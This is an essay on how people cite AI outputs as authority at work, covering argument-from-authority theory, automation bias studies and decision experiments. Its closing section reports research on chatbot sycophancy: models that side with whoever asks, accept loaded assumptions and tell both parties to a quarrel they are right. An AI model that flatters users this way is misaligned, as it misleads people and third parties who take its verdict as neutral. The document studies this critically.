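# AI Outputs as Appeals to Authority in Workplace Hierarchies

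## Citing an AI answer as an authority

An appeal to authority is an argument that people should accept a claim because a source they consider expert asserts it. Most of what people believe about medicine, law or tax rests on such arguments, which are often good. People at work now appeal to AI outputs in the same way. Here, "AI output" means any answer, score, recommendation or classification that an AI system produces and that someone uses in a decision about a person or their work. For example, a manager quotes a chatbot on a point of bookkeeping, a hospital expects its nurses to act on a risk score, or a teacher shows a student the result of a program that estimates whether AI wrote an essay. The person citing the output usually outranks the person hearing it, and so is giving an instruction as well as arguing that a claim is true.

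In April 2025, an anonymous Reddit user complained about a chief executive who kept saying "ChatGPT says to...". According to NDTV's *Losing My Sh\*t* (2025), the user was the company's only accountant, with no chief financial officer or accounting department. The executive liked the chatbot because it answered at once. The accountant said its answers were wrong, wanted to be asked instead, and was looking for another job. Business Today's *ChatGPT is going make me end it* (2025) adds the complaint that the answers lacked the context accounting needs. NDTV quotes none of the disputed answers and gives only the accountant's side, so its readers cannot tell who was right about the books, though they can still consider whether "ChatGPT says to" was a good argument.

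The case does not seem to be isolated. Gilman (2025) reported in *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* that around 60% of managers rely on AI for decisions about the people they manage. In the newsletter article *Does your boss have AI brain?*, a marketer describes managers who run copy awaiting their approval through AI and hand it back with the words "here, use this".

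### The source, and the rank of the person citing it

AI outputs differ in where they come from and how easily they can be checked. A chatbot's answer depends on what one person typed and left out, and that person may be the only one who has seen the exchange. A score from an adopted system, such as a hospital's risk score, comes from software that the organisation chose for a purpose, and staff can compare last year's scores with what happened to the patients. A classification puts a case under a label. For example, an AI detector (software that estimates whether AI wrote a text) may label a student's essay as machine-written, which the student will experience as an accusation. An organisation can adopt a detector too, so the kinds overlap, but labels deserve separate treatment because they don't show how close the call was.

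*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The prediction is a sort of testimony, which the owner uses to plan the afternoon. According to the paper, a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. A risk score with a tested, narrow use can meet that condition much more easily than a chatbot that will answer any question.

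Authority here means epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose word is a reason to believe something. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's stricter definition, which makes authority relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal, such as forming true beliefs. The source must be in a much better position to know than that person and be able and prepared to help, and the person must correctly believe all this. So ChatGPT may well be an epistemic authority on accounting for a chief executive who never studied it, but not for the company's accountant. Some philosophers would deny that any machine can be an authority, arguing that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange leans the other way, as does Rico Hauswald. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Hauswald's view that an AI can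 count as an authority in a functional sense, because people depend on it much as they depend on experts who know more than they do and whose reasoning they cannot follow.

Positional authority is the right, attached to a post, to decide and to have others obey, and it requires no knowledge. The argumentation theorists Walton and Koszowy (2014) call it administrative authority in *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy*. Their example is a doctor who advises a patient on medication and, in another case, revokes an elderly person's driving licence. The advice carries weight because of what the doctor knows, while the revocation rests on the doctor's professional standing. Someone who argues from positional authority reasons that this person holds authority in this institution and tells me to do something, so I should do it. The sensible doubts about such an argument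 concern jurisdiction: whether the hearer comes under the institution, whether the order fits the circumstances, whether the hearer has understood it, and whether the speaker really holds the post. Walton and Koszowy also check whether the speaker gave an order or made a claim, which matters because the right to give orders does not support a claim about the world.

"ChatGPT says to" both reports a claim (this is the correct treatment) and gives an order (do it), so an employee who doubts the claim seems to be resisting the order. An order can also borrow the authority of expertise. Walton and Koszowy describe a superior who lacks knowledge in a field but still wants to be an authority for the employee, and so gives orders that stress rank. With a chatbot, that superior has a better option, which is to give an instruction that looks like an expert's conclusion. Walton and Koszowy hypothesize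 that confusion between the authority of expertise and the authority of rank best explains how such appeals become fallacious. They find the social side of this confusion in John Locke, who remarked that people think it immodest to question anyone of established dignity. Fear also discourages employees from questioning a boss, since a boss can punish disobedience.

An organisation can also give an AI output positional authority without a boss quoting it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI that recommends how to share out work. In one firm, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides. In another, the same software's recommendations become default assignments, and employees have to justify any exception they want. Staff in the second firm may have to follow the software even if they distrust it.

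### Walton's scheme and its six questions

Logic textbooks long listed the appeal to authority among the fallacies. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, holds that many such appeals are reasonable and sets out their form so that a hearer can find the weak places. In its original version the scheme has three premises:

- E is an expert in domain D.
- E asserts that A is true.
- A lies within D.
- Therefore, A is plausibly true.

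A later version merges the third premise into the first. In either version the argument is defeasible, meaning that it holds provisionally and new information can defeat it. The hearer tests it with six questions. Once the hearer asks one, the argument lapses until its proponent answers adequately. The hearer must then ask another or accept the conclusion. Walton admits that this is a little too simple, since some questions undermine the argument as soon as they are asked, while others have no effect unless evidence supports them.

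| Walton's question | A chatbot's answer | A score from an adopted system | A detector's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source? | General test results exist, rarely for this firm's questions | The organisation can demand a validation study on this very task | It depends on the error rates, above all how often the detector flags innocent writers |
| Field: does the claim lie in the source's field? | Accounting rules, yes; this company's books, only if someone supplied them | Only for patients like those in the validation study | Only for texts like those in the test set |
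| Opinion: what exactly did the source assert? | The hearer needs the whole prompt and the whole reply | A probability of a defined event, which is no instruction | An estimate about a text, which is no finding of misconduct |
| Trustworthiness: is the source reliable? | The answer may lean towards what the asker wanted | Someone set the alarm threshold, for reasons worth knowing | The seller may or may not publish its product's mistakes |
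| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Ask again in neutral words, ask another model, ask the accountant | Compare the clinician's own assessment | Compare a teacher who knows the student's writing |
| Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence? | The reply may cite a rule that anyone can look up | Staff can check the inputs even if nobody can follow the weighing | Often nothing beyond the text; drafts must come from the student |

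The opinion question is especially important with chatbots because their answers can depend on how a question is worded. An executive who types "can we book this as revenue now?" has asked something different from one who types "when may a company book revenue on a contract it has not fulfilled?" The first wording may suggest which answer the executive wants, and chatbots tend to agree with the person asking (sycophancy). A colleague who hears only "ChatGPT says yes" can't tell what was asked or whether the chatbot was just agreeing with the executive.

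Walton also borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that is useful to anyone low in a hierarchy. A rebutter shows that a claim is false, while an undercutter shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. For example, if a red light is shining on an object that looks red, its appearance no longer shows that it is red, though it may be. Proving the chief executive's figure wrong would be a rebutter, but an accountant can also undercut it by showing that the chief executive never gave ChatGPT the contract, without yet knowing the right figure.

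A supervisor at the emergency dispatch centre in Copenhagen could make a sound appeal to an AI's authority. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a system there that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had significantly higher sensitivity than the human dispatchers (it caught a larger share of the real arrests), and it caught them faster. Its specificity, the share of other calls that it correctly did not flag, was similar but lower. Suppose the supervisor tells a dispatcher, "the system has flagged this call, so treat it as a possible arrest." The appeal is sound even though the system gives no reasons for its alerts, because the evidence of its expertise comes from this task and this centre. That expertise has a known gap with callers who have dialects or accents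 or who speak no Danish. The supervisor's wording also matters, because a false alarm may take an ambulance away from someone else. A smaller share of the system's alerts than of the dispatchers' own suspicions proved correct, so an alert supports "possible arrest" but falls well short of "certain arrest".

The chief executive's appeal fails, at least as the accountant tells it. In an invented example, the company pays $12,000 on 1 October for a year of software. ChatGPT's answer is to spread the cost, a standard treatment that by the end of December records $3,000 as an expense and leaves $9,000 on the balance sheet as a prepayment. But the company has a written policy of immediately expensing anything under $15,000, which the accountant knows and the executive forgot to mention. The appeal fails on the field question because ChatGPT had no access to the policy, and on the consistency question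 because the company's only accountant disagrees. The executive can't answer either objection. The conclusion might still be true (perhaps the policy is a bad one), but the citation is no longer a reason to accept it.

### What an accurate answer could settle

Disputes of fact concern what is true, such as whether a customer paid, what an accounting standard requires, or whether a caller's heart has stopped. Disputes of judgement concern how to weigh facts everyone may already know, such as how large a reserve to keep against unpaid invoices, or how many false alarms to tolerate for each extra cardiac arrest caught. Disputes of entitlement concern who may decide and whom they must hear before deciding.

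A sufficiently accurate AI, given the relevant information, could settle a dispute of fact. It can improve a judgement by working out the consequences of each choice, but the choice still depends on how much risk the owners will accept. In a dispute over who is entitled to decide, it can report the rule, because what a company's articles say about who approves the accounts is a fact, but it cannot give the approval. Real disputes mix these questions. In the post, the accountant complains about wrong answers and also about an executive who bypasses the one person hired to give the right ones. The second complaint would stand even if every answer turned out to be correct.

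### The case for deferring

The executive could reasonably reply that the chatbot may be better at accounting than the accountant. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that this 2026 model matched or beat industry professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's own test, reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was 91.1% accurate on accounting work.

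Philosophers call the general form of this the track-record argument. As Lange sets it out, if a source reliably outperforms you, your best route to the truth is to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because balancing that verdict against your own evidence risks reducing accuracy. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who received algorithmic recommendations predicted better than people without them but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In a randomised trial of the Copenhagen system on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone, although the system itself missed fewer patients. Hildt suggests poor training, distrust and the number of false alerts as likely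 reasons, but nobody has studied which of these was responsible. On this view, the accountant who insists on an independent opinion will cause the company to make more mistakes.

The argument holds for the kinds of work the track record covers. But an average describes performance across a range of tasks, and colleagues seldom disagree about the typical one. OpenAI concedes that GDPval's one-shot tasks leave out the work of building up context. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tried to include some of that work in *APEX-Accounting*. Accountants wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, each with its own accounting system, spreadsheets and other files. Nine frontier models had to reconcile accounts, post transactions and produce reports. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks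 right on all eight attempts.

*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reported these results in July, and newer models have come out since. Its test covers month-end bookkeeping but not tax or audit. The results are also not quite the evidence the accountant would want, because Kern and colleagues traced about seven in ten failures of the top three models to flawed reasoning rather than a failure to find information. So the models struggled with company-specific work even when they had the company's files, which an executive's one-line question does not supply.

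Access to local facts, such as knowledge of a particular client, also doesn't guarantee that a person will use them well. *Man and machine* reports a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers added details from the case reports, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances, to a predictive model. The enlarged model predicted the better judges' decisions more closely and the worse judges' decisions less closely. This suggests, though the sample is small, that the better judges were picking out the relevant details.

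Lange's proposal fits this evidence fairly well. It has users defer by default to a system of proven superiority unless the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this default. The accountant with the written policy has the kind of reason Lange has in mind, unlike an accountant who just dislikes chatbots.

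Being right about a question does not give someone the right to decide it. In a debate about whether economists should have more votes than other citizens, the philosopher David Estlund called the inference from one to the other the expert/boss fallacy, and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" (Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, 2006). In a follow-up, Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund made clear that the question can have a satisfactory answer. In a company it usually has one, because the owners or the board appointed the chief executive. Being right about an entry therefore does not entitle the accountant to overrule the executive. The executive can decide without a chatbot's support, but even a correct chatbot gives the executive no power over what belongs to someone else, such as an outside auditor's opinion.

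*Authority and Expertise* allows that superior reliability could create a duty to obey, but only where obedience makes up for the subject's own unreliability, and only if a policy of obeying does not lead the subject into very similar problems. The second condition is hard for the chief executive to meet, because someone who knows too little accounting to answer the question may also know too little to notice what the prompt left out.

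### A system that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose an accounting system is right 99 times in 100, an accountant is right 90 times in 100, and their mistakes are independent. Over 10,000 questions, the system errs 100 times and the accountant 1,000 times. The system alone is right in about 990 cases, and the accountant alone in about 90. So when the accountant objects with nothing more than a contrary opinion, the system is right eleven times out of twelve, and it is better to defer to it.

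Now suppose the accountant has a document the system never saw, such as a signed amendment to a contract. Suppose also that such documents turn up in half of the cases where the system is wrong and in one in a thousand of the cases where it is right. Over the same 10,000 questions, that makes 50 documents against wrong answers and about 10 against right ones. When the accountant can produce such a document, the system is therefore wrong about five times in six, even though its average accuracy is still 99%. For the system to be more likely wrong than right, the contrary evidence must be more than 99 times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. A contract amendment might meet that threshold, but a hunch falls far short of it.

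A 99% accuracy figure can also mislead when an AI tool assigns labels. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of AI-written essays and 99% of human-written ones, and 10 students in 1,000 hand in AI-written work. It will flag about ten of those students and about ten innocent ones, so a flag alone means only about a 50% chance that the student used AI. Accuracy is harder to define for questions of judgement, such as how cautious a company should be, because there is no answer key. "Right" would have to mean agreeing with somebody's judgement, and people would then argue about whose judgement to use.

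An AI system that was always right would end disputes of fact, but not disputes about authority or procedure. Suppose such a system finds that an accountant makes more mistakes than a replacement would, and the chief executive dismisses the accountant on that finding. The accountant can no longer dispute the finding, but can still ask, just as reasonably as if the system were less accurate, whether the executive had the power to dismiss, whether the contract promised a hearing, and who could reverse the decision.

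An executive who takes the 99 seriously would therefore do better to replace "ChatGPT says to" with something like "the company follows this system unless you can show me a fact it did not have." That is openly an order, it claims no more for the system than the tests support, and the accountant knows which objection will count. It works only if somebody still looks for such facts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Users of a system that is nearly always right also get very little practice in catching its errors.

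## Automation bias and its limits as an explanation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It offers a simple explanation of why "ChatGPT says to" works on people, which is that they rely on machines too much. Psychologists have studied the bias since the early 1990s, first in pilots and later mostly in clinicians, and the evidence for it is good. But nearly all of that evidence concerns how people respond to a machine, whereas the accountant who complained about ChatGPT also had to deal with a chief executive.

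### Pilots, students and an unreliable assistant

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire, with an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

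Shutting down the wrong engine is an error of commission, in which someone follows an incorrect output despite available information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a pilot on autopilot does not correct a drift in altitude even though the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan. An accountant would commit an error of commission by posting an entry that the software recommends but the contract rules out, and an error of omission by paying a duplicate invoice that the software failed to flag.

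In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both errors with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

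Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was really 94%. This counts against one common explanation of automation bias, that people trust machines too much. It fits better with the explanation that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues built into their definition, in which people use a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. People can do that even if they don't think the machine is especially good.

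Jovchevski and colleagues allow for both explanations. They call automation bias weak when the user never consults readily available evidence against the output, and they regard this as something like negligence. In strong automation bias, the user has seen the evidence but follows the output anyway, treating the machine as the higher authority. Only someone with the strong form has accepted an appeal to authority.

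### One wrong entry, several possible causes

An accountant books a payment as an AI system recommends, and the entry turns out to be wrong. If the accountant ignored a contract that contradicted the recommendation, that is automation bias. If no contract was available and the system had an excellent record with such payments, the accountant was justified in relying on it and was unlucky. For this reason, Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if there was contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction when nothing contradicts it makes the same error without being biased. They would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so an organisation that gives reviewers only a few seconds per case can't blame the resulting errors on the reviewers' psychology.

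The accountant may instead have read the contract, concluded that the system was wrong, and booked the payment anyway because the chief executive had said to. This is obedience to a superior and requires no belief about machines. The ledger looks the same in each case, so an investigator would have to find out what the accountant looked at and thought.

Justified reliance can be very common. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, saw an AI's recommendation, and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They adopted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 95.9% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. When they rejected the AI's recommendation, they were right only 31.7% of the time. A researcher who counted only changes of mind would conclude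 that these clinicians deferred far too readily, even though 71 of the 87 wrong final diagnoses in these disagreements came after a clinician rejected the AI's recommendation.

The same study shows that deference doesn't explain every bad outcome. After AI support, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the clinician in only 13 of these cases. In the other 33, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared, which automation bias can't explain.

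People also make the opposite mistake. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or reject a machine's advice even though the machine performs better, often after seeing it err. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) tested doctors on images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, the doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) concludes that relying too little on AI does more harm than relying on it too much.

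That conclusion is less surprising when the AI is usually right. An AI that is right 95 times in 100 gives its users five opportunities to follow it into error and 95 to reject a correct answer. If users accept three of the five wrong answers and reject ten of the 95 correct ones, they are far more likely to accept a given wrong answer than to reject a given correct one, but aversion still causes more than three times as many errors as automation bias.

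### Experiments with planted errors

Good systems rarely fail, so researchers studying how people respond to failures usually introduce errors themselves. In a 2023 experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI's, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops are very large, but they include any benefit from correct suggestions, since the figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones rather than with none. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs further testing, a grade below a demonstrated effect.

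*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know the physicians' groups scored their reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

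These physicians could choose whether to use the chatbot, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it. Because some physicians didn't look, and the chatbot's answers contained no errors in half of the treatment group's cases, the averages probably understate the effect of a flawed answer on someone who reads it. But the trial had no group working without AI, so its results don't show whether a chatbot that is wrong half the time is worse than no chatbot.

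Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, first asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs, without AI, whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). The participants then made six more judgements each, 1,338 in total, with AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a correct recommendation than with an incorrect one. If someone had an even chance of being right with an incorrect recommendation, a correct one would raise that chance to about 91%. Introducing the AI made no clear difference overall compared with the first round, because its effect depended so heavily on whether its recommendations were right.

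Some of this deference may have been reasonable given what the participants knew. Kücking et al. (*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*) told participants in an earlier experiment with wound images that they would see recommendations, but not that the recommendations could be wrong.

Smaller effects appear when the AI makes its own mistakes and experts give estimates on a scale. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate in view. Their performance improved overall. The rate at which they gave up a correct first assessment for a wrong one under the AI's influence was about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies.

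Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has already seen. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from zero (ignoring it) to one (adopting it completely). Using a statistical model based on a similar weighted average, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, which they call a moderate anchoring effect. But they cite the view that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, and that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The near-equal weighting is therefore good evidence that the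 AI influenced the experts, but it does little to show that the influence was excessive.

### Evidence that people do not simply defer

In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the physicians with access had just adopted its answers, they would have scored about as well as it did.

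*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and sends the specialist a report with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had received PreA's reports from notes by doctors who had not. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.57. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

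The trial is reassuring, but it doesn't quite show that the doctors thought independently of the chatbot. PreA's diagnoses substantially agreed with the doctors' notes in about two thirds of the cases, and outright disagreement was rare. When a chatbot mostly suggests what the doctor would have written anyway, copying it and thinking independently will produce similar notes. The trial also planted no errors, so the doctors had few occasions to show whether they would resist one. And they spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, which may have been too little for it to influence them much.

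People may also follow an algorithm's advice because it fits what they already believe. This is called selective adherence, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc discuss alongside automation bias in their 2022 work on public-sector decisions. For example, a supervisor who thinks an employee is idle accepts a low productivity score at once but looks for faults in a high one. The supervisor can then cite the low score to support an opinion they already held.

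Selective adherence can't account for the pathologists who gave up their own correct estimates. It may matter more in offices than in laboratories, though, because managers choose which outputs to mention, whereas experimenters control what participants see. Colleagues who hear about the low score but never the high ones may conclude that the manager defers to the machine, when the manager would have reached the same view without it. Warning such a manager about automation bias would do little good.

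### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Experience usually protects people from automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 radiology residents assessed 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Residents early in their training recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. On cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. Each group had only ten residents, so the exact sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, however, were still substantially affected.

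Experience does not protect against every error either. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more susceptible to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even when the AI agreed with it. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were confident when working alone relied on the AI less, whereas those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. A manager's confidence after using a chatbot may therefore come from relying on it.

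Deference also grows as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026). An accountant can look up a cited tax rule in a few minutes, but a nurse has no comparable way to verify a score that combines dozens of measurements. Time pressure should also increase deference, but the results are mixed. When Rosbach and colleagues limited experts' time, the experts relied more on the AI. They did not abandon correct assessments more often, but their wrong answers were further from the truth. Other experiments have found less reliance on automation under time pressure.

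Explanations give the user something to check, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. LMU Klinikum (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of three outputs: a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step explanation. Yet Liu and colleagues conclude that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

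Both findings make sense if the value of an explanation depends on the reader. A radiologist can compare each step of an explanation with the image. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it. A chief executive reading ChatGPT's reasons for an accounting entry is a layperson in this respect. In the research, people also deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a judgement, and physicians deferred particularly strongly when an explanation came first.

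Holding people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias less than one might hope. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

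### When a superior cites the machine

None of the experiments above had a superior cite an AI output to a subordinate, and none asked a third party to judge between a person and an AI. In the closest one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events the machine had not announced (errors of omission) and to follow instructions that other instruments contradicted (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced the errors of commission but not those of omission. A second person is evidently not much of a safeguard when both are watching the same machine. But the study did not examine how one crew member might use the machine to win an argument with the other.

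A workplace dispute involves at least two decisions. The experiments apply fairly directly to the chief executive's decision, made alone with ChatGPT, about what to believe. They apply poorly to the accountant's decision about whether to comply, because the accountant may believe none of the output and still comply out of fear for the job or because the firm rewards compliance. Automation bias would then explain why the executive gave the order but not why the accountant followed it. If a board member or a human resources officer has to settle the matter, that person may be influenced by ChatGPT's output, by the executive's rank, or by a wish to avoid trouble.

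It is rarely possible to tell from a real accident whether operators believed a system or felt obliged to act on it. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues present this as a case of automation bias, because the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats despite having seen that some of its displays were wrong. This fits the strong form of the bias, but soldiers who doubted the system and thought their orders required them to act on it could have done the same. Asking people afterwards may not settle the question, since Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had never been there.

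An experiment could separate belief from obedience by giving participants a wrong figure along with a document that contradicts it. The researchers would vary whether the figure is attributed to an AI or a human expert and, independently, whether a colleague of equal rank or a superior who will evaluate the participant passes it on. Each participant would first write down privately what they think the right figure is, then enter a figure that the colleague or superior can see. If participants privately accepted the wrong figure more often when it was attributed to an AI, that would be evidence that they give AI output more weight than an expert's judgment. If the superior affected only the answers others could see, that would be evidence of obedience. If the AI label shifted private answers more when a superior passed on the figure, then rank would be making the AI output more believable,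 an effect that experiments with one person and a screen cannot detect.

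## How the person asking shapes the answer

In the experiments on automation bias, the researchers chose the question and the participants saw only the output. A chief executive who consults ChatGPT chooses the question, which weakens any appeal to the answer. An authority's word supports a claim only to the extent that the authority would have answered differently if the claim were false. A consultant who agrees with whoever is paying provides no evidence by agreeing, however much the consultant knows. A chatbot can lack independence in the same way, because the asker frames the question, its answers tend to favour the view the asker seems to hold, and the asker can keep trying until it gives an answer they like.

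### Advice about one's own conflicts

The most studied effect is the tendency of AI models to side with the person asking. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The voters had decided against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

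The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. After these chats, people who had been endorsed felt about 25% more in the right than those who had been criticised, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined conflicts produced larger effects, of up to 62% and 28% respectively.

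These figures compare endorsement with criticism, because participants tended to read even neutral replies as mild endorsement. They don't show how much worse off people are than if they had asked nobody. They do show that people follow the chatbot's verdict, and the Reddit test shows which way that verdict tends to lean. Participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair", and it influenced them more when they thought it objective. So a manager may sincerely cite such a chatbot's reply as a neutral opinion.

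The test in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) depends much less on Reddit voters, so it is less open to the objection that the voters are harsh and the models merely lenient. Klem and Peters gave four chatbots each of 1,000 conflicts twice, once as each side would describe it, and asked only whether the writer was at fault. They used both the consumer apps and the interfaces that companies provide for software developers. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the chatbot cleared both sides.

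| Chatbot | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

The test may overstate the inconsistency somewhat, since a chatbot that found neither person at fault could only clear both. Even so, two people who each ask a chatbot about their quarrel can easily both be told they are right. Suppose the chief executive and the accountant each describe their dispute to ChatGPT, and each is told that the other is being unreasonable. A board member who saw only the executive's answer would think that an outside source had settled the matter, although the two answers together give no indication of who was right.

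### The wording of the question

A question can also contain an assumption that the answer accepts. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) gives the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?" A reply that lists good tactics accepts that the coworker is difficult. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, eight models left the user's assumptions unchallenged in 90% of their replies, compared with 60% for human advisers.

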